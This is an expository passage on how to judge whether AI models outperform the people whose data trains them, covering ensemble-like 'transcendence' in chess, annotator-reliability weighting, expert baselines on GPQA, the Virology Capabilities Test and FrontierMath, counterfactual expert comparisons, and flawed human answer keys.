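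The gain came mainly from a small number of positions. The researchers took 100 games played by the model with the 1000 limit and compared its moves with those it might have made at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the model's chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time, instead of 23% at a temperature of 1. This fits the idea that voting removes occasional blunders, since one blunder can lose a game that was going reasonably well.

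Zhang and colleagues suggest that voting among many 1000-rated players can produce play at about 1500 because each resembles a 1500-rated player who makes scattered mistakes. The third model may have failed to improve on its sources because the difference between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated player is more than scattered mistakes. If most 1500-rated players fail to understand the same things, a vote among them can't supply that understanding.

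To check this, the researchers measured how much players varied in their choice of move. Their measure is 0 when everyone plays the same move and 1 when every legal move is equally common:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) / log₂(number of legal moves),

where p(y) is the share of players who chose move y. Variety fell as the rating limit rose, as the explanation predicts. But the measure covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which are mostly in the opening and endgame, whereas many games turn on positions that occur only once in the database. All three models also ended up near 1500. A limit on how well so small a network can play without a board might therefore explain some of the result, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

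A rating of 1500 is roughly average for a player, according to a blog post by Zhang and Malach (2024), also called *Transcendence*. Even the weakest level of Stockfish would usually beat the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1800 would take about 85% of the points against an opponent rated 1500. The model surpassed everyone in its training data because the researchers had removed all the stronger players.

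Critics object that "transcendence" is a grand name for a familiar ensemble effect, in which combining many imperfect predictions produces a better one. When Francis Galton averaged fair visitors' guesses of an ox's weight, the result was more accurate than most of the individual guesses, but people don't describe the average as transcending the visitors. The critics add that the benefit disappeared in the experiment once the players became competent, so it is a poor guide to how a model might surpass real experts.

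Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* defends Zhang and colleagues' work, pointing out that they define the term carefully and don't treat their result as a sign of general intelligence. According to the newsletter, the work is valuable because it explains how a model can extract knowledge scattered across a group. Zhang and colleagues warn that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

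The critics are right that the name suggests much more than a rating of 1500. But the mathematics adds something to the story of the ox. Galton set out to average the guesses, whereas nobody programmed the chess model to take a majority vote, and the proof shows that imitation at a temperature of 1 would not have produced one. The objection also applies only to denoising, because averaging can't explain a model that gives a lawyer's answers about contracts and a chemist's answers about solvents.

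### Following the source that knows the subject

Imagine an exam with ten subjects and ten specialists. Each specialist knows all the answers in one subject, which makes up a tenth of the exam, and guesses among four options everywhere else. Each therefore scores

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 25% = 32.5%.

A model that follows the right specialist on every question scores 100%, more than three times any specialist's score, even though some specialist already knew each answer.

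A model can do this without a list of who knows what. If the specialists answer many times and guess afresh each time, the right answer makes up 32.5% of the answers to a question and each wrong one makes up 22.5%. At a low temperature, the model always gives the right answer. Zhang and colleagues prove this for specialists who answer at random outside their own fields, provided the test covers more than one field.

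But outsiders often repeat a popular mistake instead of guessing at random, and then the right answer may no longer be the most common one. If all nine outsiders in a subject believe the same wrong answer, the specialist would have to write more than nine times as much on that subject as each outsider for the right answer to appear more often than the wrong one.

Abreu and colleagues express this requirement mathematically for two sources, a and b. Write r_x(f_a) for a's expected reward on question x, and g(a|x) for the probability that a rather than b wrote about it. A model that imitates both can beat both only if

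E[(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where E is the average over the test questions. In other words, on average, whoever is better on a question must also write more about it.

A lawyer and a cryptographer who are each always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's will each score 50% on a test divided equally between the two fields. If each writes 80% of the text on their own field, both brackets have the same sign on every question, and the condition's value is 1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6. A model that imitates the text scores 80% even at a temperature of 1. The earlier proof that imitation alone can't beat the best source doesn't apply, because it assumed that every source was equally likely to answer every question.

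Whether real writing meets this requirement depends on the subject. Cunningham (2023) observes in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that a language model will answer questions about bugs like an entomologist but questions about astrology like an astrologer. The people who write most about a conspiracy theory or a pseudoscience are often the least accurate, so a model that imitates them may do worse than the average person.

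Abreu and colleagues tested both denoising and selection on facts that no existing model could have been trained on. They took a network of facts based on Wikidata, an online database, and replaced its people, places and other items with invented ones. They created simulated experts, each with its own copy of the network containing some false facts, and generated paragraphs stating what each expert believed. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs and tested whether it completed sentences with the true facts.

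In the denoising experiment, each expert's errors were independent. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% of the sentences correctly at temperature zero. On a typical fact, 80 of the 100 experts are wrong, but they scatter their answers among many people or places, so the 20 correct answers can easily be the largest group. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the 20% that a single expert knew.

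In the selection experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave experts different levels of accuracy in different clusters. Each expert knew either 1% or 10% of the facts overall. If an expert's accuracy in a cluster was s, the expert wrote down a fact from that cluster with probability

αs + (1 − α).

When α is 1, experts never write about clusters they know nothing about. When α is 0.8, they write down 20% of the facts that come up in those clusters and get them wrong. The model's accuracy rose as α increased, and with enough experts it became almost perfect, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

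These experts followed a rule for when to keep quiet, which real writers don't. But the experiment shows that a model can far outscore every one of its sources without adding any knowledge. The researchers had written down the full network of true facts, and every fact the model got right was already in it.

### Joining facts from different sources

Composition can produce an answer that none of a model's sources had, as when the botanist's and the geologist's separate facts together implied that a hillside contained nickel. Abreu and colleagues studied composition with questions that need two facts. For example, one expert might know the country where an invented person was born, and another might know that country's capital. Neither could name the capital of the person's birth country alone, but their two facts together give the answer.

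For this experiment, each simulated expert knew a single cluster of facts and made no mistakes. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. They also gave it up to 80,000 two-fact examples, with both facts from the same expert, to teach it the form of the questions. The test used only questions whose two facts came from different experts.

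| Method | Accuracy on questions that no expert could answer |
|---|---|
| Shortcut, such as giving the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Direct answer | 34% |
| Direct answer, after training on paragraphs with more varied wording | 37% |
| Answer after writing out the intermediate fact | over 60% |

The model knew the single facts almost perfectly, so its main difficulty was combining them. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-fact examples in the training data. But each expert knew only a limited number of connected facts, so the researchers couldn't add examples indefinitely. Varying the wording of the two-fact examples made no difference, unlike varying the wording of the paragraphs.

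When the model writes out its reasoning, it names the country first and then only has to recall that country's capital, which one of the experts had stated. Abreu and colleagues note that written reasoning turns composition into selection. This suggests checking, for any model that shows its working, whether each step repeats something that a source had said. If so, the model's own contribution was to put the steps together.

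The 34% is better evidence that composition can happen than of how well current models do it, because the model was very small by today's standards. Some of its correct answers may also have come from shortcuts, which reach 20% without combining the right two facts. Still, composition is the only one of the three mechanisms that can answer a question when no source has the answer, whether or not that answer counts as new knowledge.

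Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not capture what they call "skill discovery". Cunningham describes a hypothetical case of one form this might take, in which a model learns from centuries of astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on a certain date, the model might give the position that astronomers' theories imply. But if asked to continue a sentence that begins by reporting an observation on that date, it might use the cycle and give a more accurate position. A model trained only on human writing could in principle learn something that no writer knew, because people also record observations they don't fully understand.

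### Testing the model against its sources combined

Before crediting a model with more knowledge than its sources, an evaluator should find out how well the sources would have scored together. This pooled baseline can be a vote, a score from sending each question to the appropriate specialist, or the item-by-item score, which counts any correct answer. The exam with ten specialists shows how much the choice matters:

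| How the specialists answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Any one specialist alone | 32.5% |
| One vote each, with ties broken at random | 42% |
| Each question goes to the specialist in that subject | 100% |
| Any correct answer counts | 100% |

The vote does badly because only one specialist knows the answer to each question and the other nine guess. A model that scored 60% on this exam would beat every specialist by 27.5 percentage points and their vote by 18. Its developer could truthfully announce that it had outperformed ten experts and their combined judgement. The model would still get 40% of the questions wrong, even though the experts together knew every answer.

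If a model beats the best individual but not the vote, denoising is enough to explain its lead. If it beats the vote but not the specialists answering in their own subjects, selection may be enough. For a fair comparison, the evaluator has to assign subjects to specialists before seeing any answers. Choosing the specialists afterwards would inflate the baseline with lucky guesses, because it would count every question that anyone answered correctly.

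The chess study compared its models with the ratings of individual players but not with a group of players. A panel of players rated below 1000, voting on every move, might also have played at about 1500.

A vote can be a very weak baseline when people differ in reliability. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, simulated three annotators of multiple-choice questions, one right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. With four options, and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, a majority vote with ties broken at random is right only about 34% of the time. A model could beat that vote by a wide margin and still know much less than the reliable annotator.

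Ghiasvand and colleagues trained a language model on such labels in several ways. Their own method, REALM, estimates how far to trust each annotator while the model is learning. It treats the chance that annotator i gives label y to question Q as

P(y | Q, i) = β_i × P_model(y | Q) + (1 − β_i) / K,

where K is the number of options and β_i is the annotator's estimated reliability. If β_i is 1, the method treats the annotator's labels as coming from the same probabilities as the model's own predictions. If it is 0, the method treats them as random guesses, and they have no effect on the model's answers. Training adjusts the model and all the β_i together, without any correct answers to check against.

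On OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, the model trained on majority votes scored 43.0% and the model trained with REALM scored 56.6%. A model of the same size trained on the correct answers scored 59.6%, so REALM recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on majority votes. In a related test where each question had only one label, REALM estimated the reliable annotator's β at 0.84 and the other two at 0.02. It could do this even though the reliable annotator was outnumbered, presumably because that person's labels followed a pattern the model could learn, while the others' errors were scattered.

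The gap was larger on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, where the scores were 39.3% and 64.8%. But PIQA has only two options, so an annotator who is right 10% of the time does much worse than guessing, and two such annotators will outvote a good one on most questions. Real annotators are unlikely to be so consistently wrong, which makes OpenBookQA the more realistic test.

Ghiasvand and colleagues also used labels from real crowds. One test used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that crowd workers had rated as toxic, neutral or healthy. They kept only the labels from the 150 workers who agreed most with the accepted answers and the 150 who agreed least. The smaller of two models scored 66.6% when trained on majority votes, 70.8% when trained on all the individual labels, and 73.1% with REALM. This selection exaggerates the usual differences between people. On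 comments that trained raters of similar quality had labelled for emotion, all the methods scored about the same.

An evaluator should rely on a plain vote only if the labellers are about equally reliable. Weighting labellers by their accuracy on a separate set of questions gives a stronger baseline, and sending questions to specialists is better still when expertise varies by subject. REALM gives each labeller one reliability score per task, so it can't represent someone who is excellent on some of a task's questions and poor on others.

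Cunningham's strictest standard for "superhuman" requires a model to have a lower error than the best human answer to each question. A model can beat the average person, the averaged answer and the best single person by reducing noise and combining specialists' answers. Cunningham argues that to pass the strictest standard, it would also have to combine information in ways that people had not, find patterns they had missed, or use knowledge that people apply but can't state.

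The questions that everyone in the group got wrong are therefore the most informative. Suppose there are 40 of them, each with four options. A model that guessed would get about ten right and have less than a 3% chance of getting 16 or more. If the model does better than luck can explain, the evaluator can try splitting each question into steps and giving each step to a different specialist. If the specialists' combined answers lead to the model's answer, the model may have succeeded by combining what different specialists already know.

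This works best when the group includes all of the model's sources, as it did in the simulated experiments. A pretrained language model has also learned from the writing of millions of people who never took the test. When it answers a question that ten specialists all missed, someone else may have already published the answer.

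## Comparing the model with the best available expert

Ten specialists who all miss a question may simply be the wrong ten. In practice, the search for the best available expert often ends with whoever agrees to take part. Six choices decide how strong the resulting baseline is:

- Match between specialism and question. Asking a physicist about organic chemistry lowers the human score and flatters the model. A fair test gives each question to someone who works on that subject.
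- Recruitment and pay. The strongest people in a field are busy. A modest flat fee attracts people with time to spare and gives them little reason to struggle with a hard question, which again flatters the model. Paying for correct answers helps.
- Time. A model may answer in minutes a question that takes a person all day, so a short limit can turn a human win into a loss.
- References and software. Experts normally look things up and run programs, and without these a test measures their memory more than their expertise. If they may use another AI system, the human score is partly a model's score.
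- One person or a team. Colleagues catch one another's mistakes and cover more subjects, which makes a team harder to beat than any of its members.
- Number of experts. The more experts an evaluator tests, the better the best of them is likely to be.

If ability in a profession follows a normal distribution, the best of five randomly chosen members is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above it. A model could therefore beat the best of five and lose to the best of 50. Even if a model beats all 20 experts in a random sample, up to 14% of the profession could still be better than the model, at the 95% confidence level. In a field of 3,000 people, that is about 400. Lowering the limit to 1% would require the model to beat all of about 300 randomly chosen experts.

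Carelessness about any of these choices usually makes the human experts perform worse. If experts beat a model in a hurried test, that result is therefore fairly reliable, unless the evaluator also handicapped the model with poor instructions or missing tools. If the model won, the test needs checking against the whole list.

Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and used measurement theory to develop recommendations and a checklist for designing, executing and reporting them. For a baseline of experts, design covers who takes part and which questions they get, while execution covers their time, tools and pay. A report should give all of this, along with the number of experts and the spread of their scores.

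Good reporting of human scores matters because other people reuse them. In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed AI models and groups of people on a single scale of ability, using human scores from published tests. Most groups had only two to four scores. The "domain expert" score on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, was an estimate by the test's makers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the "skilled generalist" was one computer science PhD student, who scored 40%, and the "top performer" was one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90%. A model that scored 60% would be 20 points above the student and 30 points below the medallist.

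### Specialists and outsiders on GPQA

GPQA, released in November 2023, is a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had or were working towards PhDs. Other specialists in the same field answered each question, as did skilled non-specialists, who had or were working towards PhDs in other fields. The non-specialists could search the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average. Across the full collection, specialists got 65% right and non-specialists 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

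GPT-4 scored 39% at the time, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025). That was about five points above highly educated people with web access and 26 points below specialists in the relevant field. A claim that GPT-4 was "better than PhDs" would therefore have been accurate or badly wrong depending on which PhDs it referred to.

Most recent scores come from GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 questions. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists two expert scores for it, 81.2% for the original specialists and 69.7% for PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited later. A model that scored 75% would beat the OpenAI recruits but not the original specialists.

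Much of the difference probably comes from how the makers chose the questions. They favoured questions that the original specialists had answered correctly and most non-specialists had missed, which raised the specialists' score and lowered the non-specialists' to 21.9%, worse than guessing. OpenAI's recruits had no part in the selection, so their score of 69.7% is the better estimate of how a new specialist would do. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 65% and 34% as the human scores on Diamond, but those are the scores for the full collection.

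The choice of baseline no longer changes the conclusion. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, or about 190 of the 198 questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a ranking the company has since archived, lists several other models above 94%. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that top scores are now too close together to distinguish the models.

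These models clearly beat the average specialist, but the human scores don't show whether they beat the best one. Those scores are averages over many people who each answered some of the questions in their own field, so GPQA, for example, has no score for its best chemist.

### Virologists answering in their own fields

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) matches people to questions more closely. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, built the test to measure practical help with failed laboratory experiments and describes it in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Much of the knowledge this requires passes between colleagues by word of mouth. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own lab work, and other experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching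 the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image.

For the human baseline, each virologist answered questions chosen to fit the fields they had named as strengths. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, they could use the internet, though SecureBio had already removed the questions on which searching would help most. The virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3, the best model in 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test.

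An average of 22.1% is better than it looks, because an answer in SecureBio's multiple-response format is correct only if it includes every correct statement in a list and no others. A person ticking statements at random from a list of five would succeed on average once in 32 attempts, or about 3% of the time.

The 43.8% and 22.1% scores come from different mixtures of questions, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered, and o3 beat 94% of the virologists. This is stronger evidence because both answered the same questions, which were within the virologist's own area of expertise.

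Recruitment is the weaker part of the baseline. SecureBio found many of its virologists at a conference and others by email. It required at least one year of graduate-level research, and the average was just under six. These are working researchers whom a laboratory might employ, but SecureBio did not select only the world's leading virologists.

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to do so. The strength of this evidence depends on how many questions each expert answered. On another SecureBio test, of very rare biological knowledge, the same version of GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. That expert's win is weak evidence of superior knowledge, as a model's win over someone who answered only a handful of questions would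 be.

GPT-5.5 also missed nearly half of the VCT questions. A few virologists had agreed on the official answer to each one. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training text contains this consensus, which individual virologists know only in part. If that is right, several virologists answering together should close much of the gap with the models. Evaluators could test this by giving panels of virologists the same questions.

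### Eight teams and 23 mathematics problems

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 contest in which people competed in teams. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems, ranging from hard undergraduate exercises to research-level questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, brought about 40 people to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including outstanding undergraduates and specialists who had or were working towards graduate degrees. They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. Teams could search the internet and write programs, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. The top three teams won prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400, and other participants received $150.

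OpenAI's o4-mini attempted the same problems:

| Who | Problems solved, out of 23 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring team | 3 | 13% |
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| Highest-scoring team | 6 | 26% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 8 | 35% |

o4-mini solved five problems, more than the average team and one fewer than the best team. A one-problem difference is far too small to show whether the model or the best team is better. Each of the five problems was also solved by at least one team.

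Epoch AI thinks the 19% understates expert ability, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. It thinks the 35% is too high, because the people had eight attempts at each problem and the model had one, and it estimates a fair figure of 20–30% for the contest. As with SEER's "Best" row, a fair comparison with the 35% would also credit the model with every problem it solved in any of eight attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later did something similar with 32 runs of GPT-5.

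The time limit may have mattered even more than the missing specialists. A team of four or five had 18 to 22.5 hours of combined working time, less than an hour per problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. At three hours per problem, a team that made no mistakes could finish only six or seven, and the best team solved six. Some of the contest problems were probably quicker because they required less background than usual, but the contest still measured only what good mathematicians can do in four and a half hours.

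Epoch AI also estimated how the teams would have scored on the full collection, which had a different mix of difficulty. Reweighting the results to match that mix gave 30% for the average team and 52% if a problem counts as solved when any team solved it. But the same method gave about 37% for o4-mini, which had scored 19% on the full collection. If the method overestimated the human scores by the same factor, they should be about 15% and 27%.

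By mid-2026 the models scored far above all these figures. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3, the part of FrontierMath that supplied the contest problems. On Tier 4, a harder set that the contest didn't use, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems.

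| Test | Human score | Early model score | Model score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Specialists: 65% on the full collection, 69.7% or 81.2% on Diamond | GPT-4: 39% (November 2023) | GPT-6 Astra: 96.0% on Diamond (September) |
| VCT | Average virologist: 22.1% | o3: 43.8% (2025) | GPT-5.5, pre-release: 52.0% (April) |
| FrontierMath | Average team 19%, best team 26%, any team 35%, on 23 problems | o4-mini: 22% on the same problems (2025) | Claude Fable 5: 87% on Tiers 1–3 (mid-2026) |

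In the FrontierMath row, the teams worked from an older version of the problems than Claude Fable 5 did, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of them in June 2026. But 87% is so far above even the generous estimate of 52% that the model would almost certainly win a rerun of the contest. The result might be different if the right specialist had several days for each problem.

### One expert or a full team

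Suppose a doctoral student's cell cultures keep dying, and the student wants to know whether a model or a senior colleague is likely to give better advice. A single expert is the right baseline here because the student can't consult a panel of the world's best virologists. A model that beats 94% of virologists in their own fields is probably the better adviser, at least on the kind of problem the VCT covers.

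However, even this student may have more than one colleague to ask. In SecureBio's article, a virologist recalls asking several colleagues for advice during a PhD, each with two to twenty years' experience of a technique, so the realistic alternative to the model was a small, informal team.

A team that covers every relevant field is the better baseline for claims about what humanity can do. No mathematician knows all the areas in FrontierMath, so a model can beat any single mathematician through breadth alone. Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning, so it chose problems for its contest that needed less background. It thought models were very likely already superhuman on the full collection if their breadth counted. A team with a specialist for each subject removes most of the advantage of breadth without changing the problems. Governments also need this baseline when they ask whether a model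 would let a well-funded laboratory do something it otherwise couldn't, since such a laboratory can hire a team.

A full team of experts may not exist in practice. Somebody has to find the specialists, pay them and decide whose answer to accept when they disagree. The "solved by any team" score doesn't account for these difficulties. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab nevertheless used that score from the FrontierMath contest, 35%, for a "committee of domain experts", though no committee achieved it. The committee's position on the Lab's scale, 2.97, depends partly on this figure. GPT-5 scored 2.81, below the committee but above the single domain expert at 2.54, so the choice of baseline changes whether the model outperforms the human experts.

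Sending each question to its specialist gives a more realistic team score, if the specialists have their usual time and tools. Evaluations should report this score alongside the average score of individual experts, because a model that scores between the two gives better advice than most people can find but still does worse than a well-organised group.

### What the right specialists would have done

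When a model solves an open problem, no people have taken the same test. The model can be compared with those who had already worked on the problem, but there may have been few of them, or they may have come from the wrong field. A more demanding comparison is with what the right specialists would have done if someone had assembled them and given them the same amount of time (the "counterfactual expert").

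The number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood compared an OpenAI model with human experts after it disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Her comments appear in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a collection by nine mathematicians. Wood believes that if experts like these nine had set out a month earlier to find a counterexample, and had spent as long on it as they later spent studying the model's solution, they would have found one. But she adds that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group, and that the experts might not have agreed to join.

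Several of the other comments support her. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, lists what a mathematician would have needed: a lot of time to spend on the problem, a willingness to try to disprove the conjecture, faith that Erdős's original construction could be extended using other number systems, and enough knowledge of an advanced part of number theory to complete the argument. Each requirement is demanding but within human ability. Most people had probably been trying to prove the conjecture, because Erdős believed it.

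There is also evidence that an expert with the right background might not have found the counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman had that background and had briefly tried to build one from number systems of this kind. He thought of the crucial step, letting the systems grow more complex without limit, but found it daunting and made no progress. Will Sawin explains why others might have given up too. The most natural way to extend Erdős's construction is to use a single new number system throughout, but this gives essentially the same result as Erdős's whichever system one picks, so a sensible specialist could easily conclude that the whole approach was a dead end.

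Wood's imagined group also has a head start, because it knows that it is looking for a counterexample. W. T. Gowers offers a way to think about how much this is worth. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by something like

2^k + t,

where k is the length in bits of the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct the proof, and t is the time they would then need. The 2^k is there because experts without the hints could try every possible series of that length.

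Gowers points out that a hint gives more information when it is more surprising. "Look for a counterexample" would give experts one bit if they thought the conjecture equally likely to be true or false, but log₂(1/0.05) = 4.3 bits if they gave it only a 5% chance of being false. Gowers had thought a little about the problem, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Choosing number theorists to work on a geometry problem would give the group another hint. Even so, he guesses that the full series of hints would be fairly short, which favours Wood's view that the right people could have disproved the conjecture.

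Nobody can now test her claim on this problem, because suitable specialists will have heard the answer. For a future result, an evaluator could run the experiment before announcing it:

1. Recruit several teams of specialists who don't know that a solution exists.
2. Give some teams only the problem, tell others whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and give the rest further hints.
3. Allow every team the same working time, and record how many succeed with each level of help.

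The teams without hints would show whether specialists could have matched the model from the same starting point. Comparing their results with those of the teams given hints would show how much of the difficulty lay in knowing where to look.

One team would not be enough, because even three teams would all fail about a third of the time if each had a 30% chance of success. Even if ten teams failed, the chance of success for each could still be as high as 26%. Few specialised fields could supply ten strong teams. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, says that very few people work in his own area of geometry. "The same time" is also hard to define when a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. An evaluator could match hours, calendar days or cost, and the choice might change who wins.

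The choice of problems can also bias the result. Litt notes that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far has come from running models on whole lists of problems, of which they solve some. Suppose a model and a group of experts each try the same 100 open problems, and each solves five that the other doesn't. They are equally successful, but if the experts try only the five that the model solved, they score zero and look far worse. To avoid this, the evaluator has to fix the list before either side begins and count failures as well as successes.

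With enough money, evaluators could measure a counterfactual baseline for a batch of new problems, but for a single famous result they have to rely on informed opinion. Wood's opinion deserves weight because she understands the mathematics. However, Tsimerman's failed attempt is the closest thing to an actual trial, and it was too brief to settle the matter.

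## Grading answers when the human answer key may be wrong

Tests such as GPQA and the VCT score experts and models against an answer key written by people. If a model knows something that those people don't, its correct answer is marked wrong. When the labellers' own answers serve as the key, the score measures agreement with the labellers, so it can't show that anyone knows more than they do.

Suppose three labellers examine ten scans and say whether each shows a disease. The evaluator has no other source of answers, so they use the majority's answer as the key. Model T always gives the true answer, while Model M has learned to predict what the majority will say.

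| Scan | Truth, and Model T's answer | Labeller A | Labeller B | Labeller C | Key, and Model M's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | No | No | No | No | No |
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
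| 9 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| 10 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Score against the key | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Score against the truth | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Graded against the key, Model M gets full marks and looks superhuman, although it is no more accurate than any of the labellers. Model T makes no mistakes but ranks last, because some of its correct answers differ from the key.

If the answer key is right on seven scans out of ten, a model that reads every scan correctly will score 70%. A model can score higher only by matching some of the key's mistakes. So an evaluator who sees a score of 98% on labels that are probably 10% wrong should suspect that the model has learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes. In practice the evaluator doesn't know the true answers, and needs evidence from outside the group of labellers to establish them.

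### A panel that discusses its disagreements

Stronger experts can settle the answers by discussing them, a process called adjudication. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tried this on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Doctors grade it on a five-step scale from photographs of the eye. Three retinal specialists graded 1,813 photographs separately, then discussed each one they disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

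By consensus, the three specialists found moderate or worse disease in 210 photographs. Their majority vote before the discussion had missed 25 of these. Krause and colleagues used the consensus to score the specialists, as well as three general ophthalmologists and a model. In the table, sensitivity is the share of the moderate or worse cases that a grader found, and specificity is the share of the other photographs that the grader correctly rated below moderate. Kappa measures agreement across all five grades, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

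| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual retinal specialists | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% | 0.80–0.91 |
| Majority of the specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% | 0.91 |
| Individual ophthalmologists | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% | 0.80–0.84 |
| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% | 0.87 |
| Model | 97.1% | 92.3% | 0.84 |

If the specialists' vote had been the answer key, no model could have beaten it, just as none could beat the specialist in the populism study. Against the consensus, the model found 204 of the 210 cases and the vote found 185. But the model also raised 123 false alarms, compared with 10 for the vote, because the researchers had set it to catch as much disease as possible. Its kappa was below that of either majority and equal to that of the best ophthalmologist. Using the consensus as the key therefore made it possible to see that the model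 was better than the vote at finding disease and worse at ruling it out.

The choice of key also affected the comparison between models. An earlier model had an area under the curve of 0.952 against the specialists' vote but 0.942 against the consensus, while the new model scored 0.986 on both. The earlier model used small, low-resolution images in which a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, might fill a single pixel. The ophthalmologists' vote also missed microaneurysms more often than any other sign. The earlier model and the doctors probably missed some of the same faint signs, and grading against a vote marks those shared misses as correct.

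Adjudication can change the grading rules as well as correct mistakes. In discussion, the specialists agreed on more precise boundaries between grades, and they later said they had been more exact than in everyday practice. The ophthalmologists took no part in this, so some of their "errors" may be reasonable grades under the looser rules. Krause and colleagues had also adjusted the model's settings using 3,737 other photographs graded by consensus, so the model had some exposure to the stricter standard. Discussion also can't correct a mistake that the whole panel shares.

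The available experts cannot settle some disputes. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard academic questions. They confirmed 668 as written. For another 1,143, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs and a further group chose or combined them. The remaining 689, more than a quarter of the test, stayed uncertain for reasons such as unresolved disagreement between experts or a need for rarer expertise.

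### Outcomes and proofs

Recorded outcomes, such as whether a stroke patient later bled, need no panel, but luck affects them. A doctor who puts a patient's risk at 10% isn't wrong just because that patient bleeds, so evaluators need many cases to judge the forecasts. Treatment can also distort the key. If doctors spot the patients most at risk and prevent the bleeding, their warnings will look like false alarms in the records. Many questions, such as whether a sentence is populist, have no later outcome to record.

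In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof, so a correct proof passes even if every expert expected the opposite result. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and most questions outside mathematics have no formal statement to check.

### Predicting the results of neuroscience studies

Later experiments can supply answers that nobody had when the model was trained. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) uses this idea in a test called BrainBench, which is based on 2023 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. For 200 test cases, neuroscientists changed the result in an abstract but left the background and methods alone. They might, for example, replace "decreases" with "increases" throughout. The test-taker sees both versions and must pick the real one, so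 guessing scores 50%.

The models didn't answer in words. Luo and colleagues measured each version's perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the text a higher probability:

PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))),

where t is the number of words or word pieces in the text and p is the probability that the model gives to each one after reading those before it. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

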